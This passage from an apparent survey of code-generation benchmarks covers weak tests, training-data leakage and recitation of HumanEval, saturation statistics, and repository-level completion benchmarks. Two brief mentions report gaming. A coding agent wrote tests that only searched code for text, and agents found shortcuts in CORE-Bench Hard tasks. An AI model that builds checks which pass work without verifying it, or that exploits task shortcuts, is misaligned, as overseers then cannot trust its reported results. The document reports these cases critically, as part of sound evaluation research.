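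### CodeNet's samples and FixEval's tests

Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong programs CodeNet's sample cases let through. The closest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who collected 596 programs that language models had written for 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026. All passed the samples in the problem descriptions, but at least 63 (10.6%) had logical errors, not counting programs that were only too slow. CodeNet's samples also come from problem descriptions, so a similar share is a reasonable guess for recent models, and the share would probably be higher for weaker ones.

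Researchers have directly measured how many wrong human-written programs pass FixEval's tests, which come from AtCoder. In the audit of accepted C++ programs from CodeNet, one agent found 2.9% to be wrong, and four other agents raised the total to 906 of 20,375 programs, or 4.4%. This is a minimum for the sample, because the researchers counted a program only if it failed on an input that obeyed the problem's rules. They dropped 1,094 candidates that had failed only on illegal inputs.

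The much higher figure in *Who Judges the Judge*, 43.4%, is a share of problems rather than programs. The study found 3,440 bugs among 541,552 accepted solutions. If each bug belongs to a different solution, 0.6% of the solutions were wrong. Xie and colleagues probably found a higher rate because their agents designed inputs for each problem, whereas the earlier study used mostly random ones.

Applying the audit's findings to FixEval takes some inference, because the audit covered C++ programs written by people for 106 problems, while FixEval scores Java and Python repairs by models. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate all of the tests by hand. AtCoder's tests are clearly stronger than HumanEval's, as Dinh and colleagues also remark. But CodeT5 repaired only about a tenth of the programs, so wrong programs could make up a larger share of its successes than of human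 contestants' successes, for the same reason as with the weak model in the made-up example.

### Security, readability and speed

Even a complete set of output tests would miss some qualities of a program. Several of the wrong patches that Qi and colleagues examined passed the tests even though they removed a safety check from libtiff, which reopened a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) warns that patches that pass weak tests may also lack input checks. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, describes a comparison of coding assistants that assessed security and reliability separately from correctness. Readability has no effect on a program's output, so output tests cannot measure it. HumanEval also lacks time limits suited to most of its problems, so a very inefficient function can pass.

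### Do weak tests still rank models correctly?

HumanEval's wrong verdicts may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better, as long as they favour both models about equally. The results of Liu and colleagues largely support this. With one program per problem, only five of the 325 pairs formed by their 26 models change order between HumanEval and HumanEval+.

Liu and colleagues stress the exceptions. Phind-CodeLlama was three problems behind ChatGPT on HumanEval and six ahead on HumanEval+, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie with ChatGPT to a lead of two problems. Neither change in ranking appears in the same paper's results with random samples, where Phind-CodeLlama is ahead of ChatGPT on both versions and WizardCoder-CodeLlama is about eight points behind on both.

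The weak tests were more misleading about the distance between models. GPT-4 led Phind-CodeLlama by 17 points on HumanEval but by only 9 on HumanEval+, because the stricter tests rejected 20 of GPT-4's solutions that had passed before and only 7 of Phind-CodeLlama's. A shift of this size could easily determine the order of models that score within a few points of each other. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily fix this, since *SWE-ABS* found no link between the difficulty of tasks and the strength of their tests.

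Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, programmers can't tell from the ranking how far to trust code that has passed, and the tests may still be unsuitable for training. In reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for a wrong program teaches it to write similar ones. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the original CodeContests, then separately trained the same model on the problems with the most accurate tests in their own version. With the more accurate tests, its LiveCodeBench score was 81.2% instead of 78.6% on medium problems and 34.0% instead of 32.9% on hard ones.

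## 2023 onward: leaked answers and scores near the maximum

Even with perfect tests, a passing program doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it. Writing HumanEval's problems by hand protected them only until July 2021, when OpenAI put them on GitHub with their solutions and tests. After that, anyone who collected code from GitHub to train a model could collect the answers too. CodeNet and FixEval never had this protection, because their programs were public on contest sites before IBM gathered them.

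### How answers reach the training data

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, traced four routes by which benchmark data gets into a model's training data. The most direct is a copy of the benchmark itself. The training data of the open model StarCoder included a copy of QuixBugs with all 40 of its programs. A model may also train on the software projects from which a benchmark took its examples, or on the GitHub bug reports that the benchmark used. The fourth route is through coding sites such as LeetCode, because many people post their solutions on GitHub and many benchmarks reuse the sites' problems.

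*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes another, indirect way that benchmark problems can leak into training data. Developers often use one language model to write exercises for training another. If the first model has learned HumanEval problems, some of its exercises may be reworded versions of them, and the second model learns these even if its developers removed the original file from its training data.

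Developers often train models on contest solutions deliberately. A model trained on CodeContests, which includes CodeNet's problems, has probably seen accepted programs for many of FixEval's test problems.

### Searching the training data

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP:

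1. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length, and scored their edit similarity from 0 to 100.
2. They kept the 500 closest matches and compared them again with Dolos, a plagiarism detector that looks at syntax trees and so ignores names and layout.
3. They took the higher of the two scores, and counted a solution as seen if it reached 100.

Text and structure comparisons each find copies that the other misses. A function with different names scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. A commented-out copy scored 91 on text and 0 on structure, because a parser skips comments. Both comparisons could miss a solution rewritten with a different method.

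The table first gives the share of solutions with a perfect match. It then gives the share of problems that each of two models solved, among the 10% of problems with the closest matches and the 10% with the most distant ones. StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack and Pythia on the Pile.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match in the Pile | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Perfect match in the Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |
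| StarCoderBase, closest tenth | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| StarCoderBase, most distant tenth | 31.3% | 22.0% |
| Pythia, closest tenth | 56.3% | 40.0% |
| Pythia, most distant tenth | 0% | 8.0% |

Many of these matches can't be leaks, although Riddell and colleagues call this severe contamination. The Pile dates from 2020, before either benchmark existed, so its matches must be similar functions that programmers happened to write. Some perfect matches also behave differently. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are `>= 0`, and its match in the Stack counts those that are `<= 0`.

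The score gap between the closest and most distant problems is also a poor measure of leakage, because functions that many people have written tend to be easy. Pythia has a gap of 56 points on HumanEval even though it cannot have seen the benchmark.

MBPP allows a better test of whether leaked answers raise scores. Of its 500 test problems, 104 have a perfect match in the Stack. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile instead, solved only 11.5% of the same 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of the whole set. This suggests the 104 problems were not especially easy, so StarCoderBase almost certainly benefited from training on their solutions. HumanEval doesn't allow as clean a comparison because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also have one in the Stack.

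Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data for 83 benchmarks, which did not include CodeNet or FixEval. A program flagged pairs of similar texts, and eight annotators checked about 6,700 pairs by hand. They confirmed leaks for 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.8%), 4 of MBPP's 974 and 2 of 483 bugs in Defects4J. The Python benchmarks had an average leak rate of 4.8%, but QuixBugs alone accounts for 2.8 of those percentage points. For APPS, they found 108 leaked problems out of 10,000 (1.1%), although the paper reports 10.8%.

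Riddell and colleagues found matches for 31 HumanEval problems, while Zhou and colleagues found matches for only 3 in much the same Python files. Riddell and colleagues counted coincidental similarities as matches. Zhou and colleagues compared whole files with benchmark problems, so they could easily miss one copied function in a long file. The true number is probably in between. It would have been higher if the Stack's developers had not already removed exact copies of both benchmarks.

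On APPS, StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. This is weaker evidence that leakage raised the score than the 4.9-fold difference suggests. The percentages would fit a sample of 45 leaked problems, of which the model solved six when given three attempts at each. Many of the leaked problems also came from LeetCode and may have been easier.

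### Detecting leaks from a model's answers

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of leakage in what a model writes. One sign is low perplexity, which means the model gives a text a high probability. But ordinary code has low perplexity too. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection by perplexity alone is right only about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

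Zhao and colleagues instead train a stand-in model on half of a benchmark. They compare its answers to the two halves, for instance by how many tests they pass and how closely they resemble the reference solutions. They then train a classifier on these differences and apply it to the suspected model. The classifier identified over 65% of the 108 APPS problems known to be in StarCoder's training data.

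*The Fault in our Stars* (2024) checks whether a model's answers to HumanEval are near-copies of the reference solutions. A near-copy is stronger evidence of a leaked answer when the solution is long, since there are few ways to write a short function like `is_prime`.

The clearest evidence comes from models that reproduce problems missing from their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have learned only to continue text, three solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four HumanEval problems in order, including their descriptions, their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

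The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if its full description and reference solution both matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They also recalculated each model's score with every leaked problem marked wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Problems recited | HumanEval | With recited problems marked wrong | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 84.8 |
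| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 98.8 | 25.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 76.4 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 77.7 |

A model is not reciting by chance when it reproduces a problem description word for word, including its spelling mistake. But the adjusted scores are too low, because a model could have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them. ERNIE's ability on HumanEval could be almost anywhere between 3.7% and 100%, so the benchmark is useless for judging this model. The low recitation rates for DeepSeek and Hy3 don't prove that their training data excluded the benchmark, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. HumanEval+ doesn't avoid this issue because it uses the same problems.

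Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking include leakage checks and a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. This seems reasonable, and the recitation test shows that outsiders can do some of the checks when a model's weights are public.

### Altered problems

A model that has memorized an answer should do worse when the problem changes. Xia, Deng and Zhang (*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval into EvoEval, a set of 828 new or reworded problems. GPT-4 rewrote each problem, solved the new version twice and revised the description if the two solutions disagreed. The researchers then checked every problem by hand.

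One original problem is to count the vowels in a word. In an altered version, only lowercase vowels count, so a model that repeats the old answer will fail. The table gives the average change in score for 51 models, relative to their HumanEval scores.

| Set | Change to the problem | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Adds requirements | −58.7% |
| Creative | Retells the problem as an unusual story | −50.2% |
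| Combine | Merges two problems | −78.1% |
| Tool use | Sets a new problem and supplies helper functions | −4.9% |
| Subtle | Alters one detail | −5.0% |

The average drop of 39.4% is a bad estimate of leakage, because three of the sets are harder than HumanEval and a model with no leaked answers would also do worse on them. GPT-4 fell from 82.3% on HumanEval to 52% on the difficult set.

The subtle set is more informative because its problems are about as hard as the originals. The 5.0% understates the effect because the 100 altered problems were easier than the rest of HumanEval. Compared with the originals of those 100 problems, scores fell by 24.0%. Some of this drop is probably due to memorization of HumanEval, but a model may also write the usual version of a function because that version appeared in thousands of ordinary programs in its training data.

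Xia and colleagues also reworded all 164 problems without changing what each function should do. Models trained to follow instructions scored 3.4% lower with longer descriptions and 4.0% lower with shorter ones, while base models scored slightly higher. The instruction-trained models had evidently benefited a little from HumanEval's exact wording.

Another option is to write new problems. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* introduces one such set, Less Basic Python Problems, on which models with leading HumanEval scores did up to 43% worse. Its problems are deliberately more complex, so the drop again could reflect difficulty as well as leakage. Once published, new problems can also leak into training data.

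### Dated problems

LiveCodeBench deals with leaked answers by continually adding problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recording when each was published. Researchers can then test a model using only problems published after its training data ends.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, extended LiveCodeBench from Python to twelve languages and plotted the scores of ten leading open models by month. Scores were higher on older problems and dropped in steps around the dates when the models' training data ended. Their Python results for two periods give an idea of the size of the drop:

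| Model | October 2024 to February 2025 | February to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 19.8% | 22.1% |

The larger Qwen models lost six or seven points, much less than the drops on EvoEval's harder sets. The two smaller ones' losses could easily be chance. The later contests may also be harder. Seed-Coder's small gain is evidence against that, though a model at its level mostly solves the easiest problems, so its score would hardly change if the hard ones became harder.

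Testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends doesn't prevent every kind of leak. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a new problem may resemble an old one closely enough for a memorized solution to work. Researchers also have to know when the training data ends, and the list of dates that Ivanova and colleagues give is approximate.

CodeNet's latest submissions are from 2020, so testing a current model on only the newest ones cannot rule out leaked answers. Someone could build a new version of FixEval from recent AtCoder contests if AtCoder still publishes its tests and contestants' programs.

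### From 28.8% to 100%

HumanEval scores rose quickly after Codex. The figures up to 2024 come from an overview by Zhou and colleagues. The last two come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, whose researchers ran the models themselves.

| Year | Model | HumanEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex-12B | 28.8% |
| 2022 | PaLM-Coder | 36% |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 76.2% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 84.1% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 82.9% |
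| 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Base | 98.8% |
| 2026 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 100% |

These scores are only roughly comparable. GPT-4 scores 84.1% in this overview, 82.3% in the EvoEval paper and 88.4% in the paper on HumanEval+, presumably because the prompts and model versions differed. The two scores from 2026 come from the models that recited most of the benchmark, so they are poor evidence of progress. Still, today's leading models solve far harder problems than HumanEval's, and would presumably score close to 100% even if the answers had not leaked.

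In 2023 and 2024, practically every announcement of a strong code model included HumanEval or MBPP, according to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*. Leading developers have since switched to other benchmarks, and Ganhotra describes repair tasks from real software projects as the standard measure in their announcements. In 2026 researchers still use HumanEval to test base models, as in the recitation study, and to compare small models or training methods, as in CodeForge-MA.

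### Differences that mean nothing

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this can happen below 100%. It cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, and a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

On HumanEval, the standard error is about four points for scores near 50% but smaller near the maximum. For a model that solves 156 of the 164 problems, or 95.1%, it is

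```
√( 0.951 × 0.049 / 164 ) = 0.017
```

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula near the maximum, runs from 90.7% to 97.5%.

Two models normally face the same problems, which makes a comparison somewhat more precise. Only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't can show a difference. If the models are equally good, each such problem is like a coin toss. The best case for the stronger model is that it solves everything the weaker one does and a few problems more. The chance of so one-sided a result in either direction is then

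```
5 extra problems:   2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.063
6 extra problems:   2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031
```

At the usual 5% significance level, a five-problem lead, such as 98.2% over 95.1%, isn't statistically significant, even if the leading model solves every problem the other solves. If each model solves some problems that the other misses, the lead has to be larger still. A ranking that puts 96% above 95% is therefore not evidence that the higher-ranked model is better.

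This calculation accounts only for chance in the selection of problems, not for leaked answers, which would inflate the scores just as much if HumanEval had ten thousand problems.

### Uses of a saturated benchmark

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against retiring a benchmark as soon as the best scores bunch together. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which AI agents have to reproduce the results of research papers by rerunning their code. The researchers found that 15 tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. These flaws emerged only when agents became good at the benchmark, because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into them.

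After corrections, the leading agents still scored close to 100%, but they differed in cost and in how consistently they solved the same task. Scores also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with one set of tools and 51.3% with another.

Part of this argument applies to HumanEval. Two models that both score 95% may differ greatly in price, speed and consistency, which matters to anyone who needs many short functions. But HumanEval's problems involve no files or tools, so there is much less left to study than in CORE-Bench.

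Developers can also use HumanEval to check whether a change has damaged a model. If a developer compresses a model to run on a phone and its score falls from 95% to 80%, the compression has clearly damaged it. This check is less reliable for a model that has memorized the benchmark, since it might still reproduce the answers after losing some of its ability to program.

HumanEval isn't saturated for small models that solve around half the problems. The standard error is larger at that score level, but so are the differences between models. Leakage is the greater worry, though a researcher who trains a small model on public data can at least search that data for the 164 problems first.

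## 2023 onward: completion tests that include the rest of the project

New problems reduce the risk of leaked answers, but in HumanEval's format they would still be isolated functions. A coding assistant in an editor has access to much more code. Suppose `below_zero` belonged to a banking application. The code below the cursor would include functions that call it. The transactions would probably be objects of a type defined in another file, and the correct completion would depend on whether that type stores the sum as `amount` or `value`. The project might also use a library for exact decimal arithmetic. A model that receives only the signature and the description would lack all of this information.

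### HumanEval with gaps

HumanEval Infilling, which OpenAI released in 2022, also gives the model the code after the cursor. Each task removes part of a HumanEval reference solution, and the model has to fill the gap.

| Part removed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| One line | 1,033 |
| A block of lines | 5,815 |
| A stretch with a random start and end | 1,640 |

HumanEval's unit tests then run on the completed function, so the model doesn't have to restore the original text. If `if balance < 0:` is missing from `below_zero`, `if balance <= -1:` is also correct, because the amounts are whole numbers.

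Bavarian and colleagues found these tests more informative than measuring how well a model predicts the missing text. Changes to their training method that hardly affected prediction often made a large difference to the share of gaps the model filled correctly.

The three sets contain 8,488 tasks, but these all come from the same 164 problems. Scores are therefore less precise than the number of tasks suggests, and any leaked solution affects many tasks. Each task also still contains only one function.

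### How many real functions stand alone

In *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of Python and Java. More than 70% of the functions depended on something other than the language's built-in features and standard library, while HumanEval has no such functions.

Their benchmark has 230 Python functions from 43 projects and 230 Java functions from 10. It groups them by what they depend on, from nothing but built-in features to code in other files. The model writes a function, and the test program inserts it into the original project and runs the tests that reach it. These are ChatGPT's pass@1 scores:

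| What the function depends on | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Only built-in features and the standard library | 35.9% | 64.9% |
| Any other code | 15.5% | 19.7% |
| Code in another file of the project (part of the row above) | 9.6% | 16.1% |

ChatGPT did much worse on functions that depend on other code, but it received only each function's description, name and signature. The prompt didn't list the project's other classes or functions, so a good programmer with the same information would also have failed many of these tasks. The scores therefore show how much a model loses without context, but are weak evidence of how well it would use context.

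The published percentages also imply that only 23 of the Python functions and 44 of the Java functions need code from another file. Most of the others that depend on the project need only code from their own class or file, which an assistant can read in the open editor. Real projects may be harder, since Yu and colleagues chose functions with fewer than ten references to outside code.

### CrossCodeEval: lines that need another file

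To test whether a model can use other files, a benchmark needs gaps that the current file isn't enough to fill. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CrossCodeEval*, found such gaps automatically:

1. They collected 1,002 GitHub projects in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#, all created between March and June 2023. They dropped any project that shared an identical file with the Stack.
2. In each file, they replaced everything imported from the same project with empty classes. A code checker then reported the names that had become undefined, which are the names that only another file can explain.
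3. They kept the first use of each such name, since a model could copy later uses from earlier ones. They put the cursor at a random point before the name on the same line, and the model has to finish the statement.
4. They removed statements that were very short or long, or that appeared word for word in another file. They also removed those that a small StarCoder model completed correctly from the current file alone.

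This left 9,928 tasks. In one, a programmer is testing a class called `CaseConverter`. The name of the test suggests a method called `convert_camel_to_snake`, and the model CodeGen writes that. The real method is `camel_to_snake`, which is in another file, and CodeGen gets it right once the prompt includes the class.

A whole project rarely fit in the prompt of a 2023 model, so Ding and colleagues had to select what to include. They cut the other files into ten-line pieces and compared each with the last ten lines before the cursor, using BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They put the five best matches, up to 512 tokens in total, in the prompt before the current file. To estimate how much better search could help, they also ran a version with the correct answer added to the search query.

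These are the results for StarCoder, with exact match in percent and edit similarity out of 100:

| Context | Python, exact match | Python, edit similarity | TypeScript, exact match | TypeScript, edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file | 8.8 | 61.1 | 6.4 | 51.2 |
| With retrieved code | 15.7 | 66.3 | 8.3 | 44.9 |
| With code retrieved using the answer | 21.0 | 68.7 | 11.0 | 46.7 |

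Retrieved code nearly doubled the exact-match score in Python, but the last filter inflated this ratio by removing up to 10% of the tasks, all of them solvable from the current file. If those had been kept and StarCoder had solved them all, it would have scored about 18% without retrieval and 24% with it. The gain of six or seven points is therefore more reliable than the ratio.

In TypeScript, exact match rose with retrieval but edit similarity fell by six points, so whether the added context appears to help depends on which score a researcher reports.

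Ding and colleagues also report that retrieval changed many individual results. With retrieved context, StarCoder failed 192 of the 235 Python tasks it had solved from the current file alone, and it solved 376 new ones. These numbers look wrong, because 192 is close to the roughly 198 failures expected if success with retrieval were unrelated to success without it. Some tasks are surely easier than others in both settings, so the comparison may have matched up the wrong tasks. That error wouldn't affect the overall scores.

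### RepoBench: finding the right code and using it

Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023), in *RepoBench*, separated two skills that CrossCodeEval combines, finding the relevant code and using it. Their test data comes from 1,075 Python and 594 Java projects created between February and August 2023. They used a parser to trace each file's imports to the code that defines them, then chose three kinds of line for the model to predict:

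- the first line in a file that uses something from another file
- a later line that does so, where earlier uses can serve as a hint
- a line that uses nothing from other files, as a control

One task is to pick the definition that the next line needs from a list of candidates. With at least ten candidates, the best method chose correctly for 17.7% of first uses in Python, compared with 6.4% for random choice. A second task supplies the context and tests only the prediction of the line. The third combines retrieval and prediction, as a real assistant must. These are Codex's exact-match scores on the combined task in Python:

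| Code from other files | First use | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 40.8% |
| Random pieces | 28.1% | 41.2% |
| Only the needed definition (none for control lines) | 30.6% | 41.1% |
| Retrieved pieces, most relevant last | 32.1% | 43.1% |

Retrieval raised the score on first uses by 5.4 points and on control lines by 2.3 points, even though control lines don't need other files. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from seeing similar code and the project's conventions rather than the missing definition. This would also explain why several retrieved pieces helped more than the needed definition alone. In Java, retrieval added only two points on first uses.

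### Why both went back to comparing text

CrossCodeEval and RepoBench score completions by exact match and edit similarity without running any code, although the HumanEval paper had argued for tests two years earlier. The main reason is that someone has to get each project to build and find a test that reaches the changed line, which also kept the older repair benchmarks with tests small. Yu and colleagues report that many open-source projects are difficult to build. If no test reaches a function, someone has to understand the project well enough to write one.

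The need to build complete systems was still an obstacle to testing in 2026. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of code completion, runs tests on small self-contained problems but uses text similarity for RepoBench, because building complete systems would have limited the study's scale. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) also uses CrossCodeEval, to check its results on a second benchmark.

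As with CodeXGLUE's unfinished lines, the answers are short enough to make text comparison fairly sensible, but it can still reject correct code. With retrieval, StarCoder got every name right and in the right order in 24.8% of CrossCodeEval's Python tasks, but matched the full text in only 15.7%. Some of the completions that account for the difference must have wrong operators or values, but others are probably correct.

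### Running the project's own tests

RepoEval, the benchmark in *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), scores some completions by text and others by unit tests. The text-scored tasks comprise 1,600 that remove a line and 1,600 that remove a call to one of the project's own functions. Another 373 tasks remove a whole function body and run the project's unit tests. These come from a separate group of six small projects that were easy to set up, with 14 to 66 Python files each, compared with 157 to 443 in the projects used for the other tasks.

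With only the current file as context, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 23.3% of the functions correctly. Adding retrieved code raised this to 38.3%. RepoCoder then uses the model's first attempt as a new search query, since a draft with a wrong function name may still resemble the code that defines the right one. This second search raised the score to 42.6%, as high as when the search used part of the real answer. However, 146 of the 373 tasks come from one project, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may help little in projects that contain few similar pieces of code.

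Other benchmarks that run tests cover more projects, but building them takes a lot of manual work. For CoderEval, Yu and colleagues gave each Python project its own environment, installed its libraries and ran its original tests to confirm that everything worked. One of the researchers then wrote more tests, aiming to run every branch of each function.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *DevEval* mainly to resemble real software. The final benchmark matches 500 real projects in features such as the number of dependencies per function. Thirteen developers spent about 674 hours writing its descriptions, according to the later version of the paper. In the first version, GPT-3.5-Turbo's highest pass@1 was 42%. *EvoCodeBench* (2024) has a similar design. Each task includes a description, the project, a list of the needed dependencies and tests. Its developers planned to update the benchmark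 regularly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) returned to filling gaps in *ExecRepoBench*, whose tasks remove expressions, statements, functions or random stretches of code from Python projects. Annotators collected or wrote tests for each project and kept only projects whose tests finished in under two minutes.

| Benchmark | Projects | Tasks | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoBench, combined task | 1,669 | 43,172 | Text |
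| CrossCodeEval | 1,002 | 9,928 | Text |
| RepoEval, lines and calls | 8 | 3,200 | Text |
| DevEval | 117 | 1,825 | Tests |
| CoderEval | 53 | 460 | Tests |
| ExecRepoBench | 50 | 1,164 | Tests |
| EvoCodeBench, first version | 25 | not given here | Tests |
| RepoEval, functions | 6 | 373 | Tests |

*GraphCodeAgent* (2025) gives the figures for DevEval, and *HumanEvo* (2024) gives the number of projects in EvoCodeBench. The two largest benchmarks don't run tests, and they cover about ten times as many projects as any benchmark that does. The projects that can be tested are unusual, because they have to install without trouble and either come with tests or be simple enough for an outsider to write some. A model's score on them may not predict how well it does on a large, old or badly tested system.

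Language models may reduce the work of writing tests. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a model reads reports of which code the existing tests miss and writes tests for that code. *PolyCodeEval* also runs each original project through the same process, which catches broken set-ups before they count against a model.

### Text scores and test results for the same completions

ExecRepoBench reports both edit similarity and pass@1, so it can show whether the cheap check is a reasonable substitute for the expensive one. At the top of the table, the two roughly agree. The five models with an edit similarity above 30 also have the five highest pass rates. Within that group the order can change:

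| Model | Edit similarity | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-C, 7B | 72.1 | 44.2% |
| DS-Coder, 33B | 45.7 | 32.8% |
| StarCoder, 7B | 30.3 | 33.8% |
| DS-Coder, 6.7B | 43.3 | 29.5% |
| Granite-Coder, 8B | 1.9 | 29.1% |
| Code-Llama, 70B | 10.0 | 24.9% |
| Code-Llama, 7B | 9.9 | 22.7% |

Yang and colleagues present Granite-Coder's result as evidence that text similarity is misleading, but it may instead reflect an error in the evaluation. The model's edit similarity is exactly zero in four of the six task types, including 377 whole functions, of which it supposedly completed 21.5% correctly. Correct code would almost always share some characters with the original. Either the similarity scores are wrong, or the model's answers were empty or irrelevant and the tests passed them anyway.

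The second possibility would affect the whole benchmark. Many models with very low edit similarity pass between 20% and 25% of the tasks, whatever their size, as would happen if about a fifth of the tests never use the missing code. A baseline that leaves every gap empty would settle this, as Naive Copy did for FixEval's partial scores. Granite-Coder-3B and DS-Coder-1.3B also have identical figures in every column of the table, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

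### Tasks taken from editor use

A benchmark built from finished projects still relies on guesses about where a programmer would want help. More recent benchmarks start from records of what people do in their editors.

For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 of over a billion code completion interactions at Microsoft, with extra weight on suggestions that programmers had rejected or heavily edited. They labelled 3,000 by hand and identified six types of difficult completion, such as using an unfamiliar library function or continuing a pattern. To protect privacy, they had three older language models write new examples of each type instead of reusing anyone's code, and people reviewed the examples. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks in six programming languages, with hidden tests. The types of gap are realistic, but each task is self-contained, with no surrounding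 project.

GPT-5.5 solved 43.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 40.5%. The researchers chose types of completion that often go wrong, so these aren't typical success rates. The order of the three is also doubtful. Claude solved only 9.9% of the C# tasks, which implies an average of about 47% in the other five languages. Kumarappan and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness in C#, but a fault in how they extracted the C# code seems at least as likely, because Mistral Medium 3.5 has a text similarity of exactly zero in C# and between 0.67 and 0.74 in every other language.

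DevBench also gives clearer evidence than ExecRepoBench that text scores can mislead. On tasks about complex syntax, DeepSeek's completions were closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67), but DeepSeek solved 32.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.4%. A language model that rated the completions for relevance and helpfulness was no better as a substitute for tests. It gave its highest scores to Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 32.1% and 35.8% of the tasks.

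*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real code. The researchers built a VS Code extension in which a user highlights some code and types a request. Requests are often as short as "fix this", or just a pasted error message, so the model has to infer the rest from the file, the highlighted code and the cursor position. They collected 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted. After they chose two languages and removed trivial or repeated requests, about 470 remained, and they managed to build working tests for 109. A coding agent could set up the environments, but it often wrote tests that only searched the code for certain text, so five programmers wrote the tests instead.

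Translating the problems into other human languages brought the total to 540. The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8%, and varying the amount of context changed scores by up to 11%. Because the 540 problems are versions of only 109 distinct problems, the standard error for the best score is closer to five points than to two.

Programmers also spend much of their time changing existing code, which tasks like filling a gap or answering a typed request don't represent well. If someone renames a field in one place, the next step is to rename it elsewhere. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which the model must predict the location and content of the next edit from the recent ones. *NES* (2025) includes cases where the right answer is to change nothing, and *Diff Diffusion* (2026) counts how often a model undoes the user's latest change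 or deletes valid code. HumanEval can't reveal such mistakes, because its prompts contain no edits to undo. However, *NES* goes back to scoring edits by exact match and edit similarity.

### Do short tasks predict work in a project?

The case for relying on short tests is that models need the same basic skill for short problems and large projects. A model that can't write `below_zero` as a standalone function is unlikely to write it correctly inside a banking application. If that skill decides most results, HumanEval's ranking of models should also hold for project work, and nobody would need to build hundreds of environments to test it.

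Yu and colleagues tested three models on both HumanEval and CoderEval. With ten attempts per Python problem, ChatGPT solved 73.0% of HumanEval and 30.0% of CoderEval, while the smallest version of CodeGen solved 22.8% and 23.5%, respectively. ChatGPT came first on both benchmarks, but its lead over the smallest CodeGen fell from about 50 points on HumanEval to less than seven on CoderEval. Missing context probably explains much of this narrowing, since a stronger model can't guess the name of an unseen function much better than a weaker one.

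Chi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' scores on EDIT-Bench and on Aider Polyglot, a set of editing tasks made from coding exercises. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by which of two completions programmers choose in their own editors. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks in the comparison, including LiveCodeBench, but 0.62 with a ranking based on people's votes on coding answers in a chat window.

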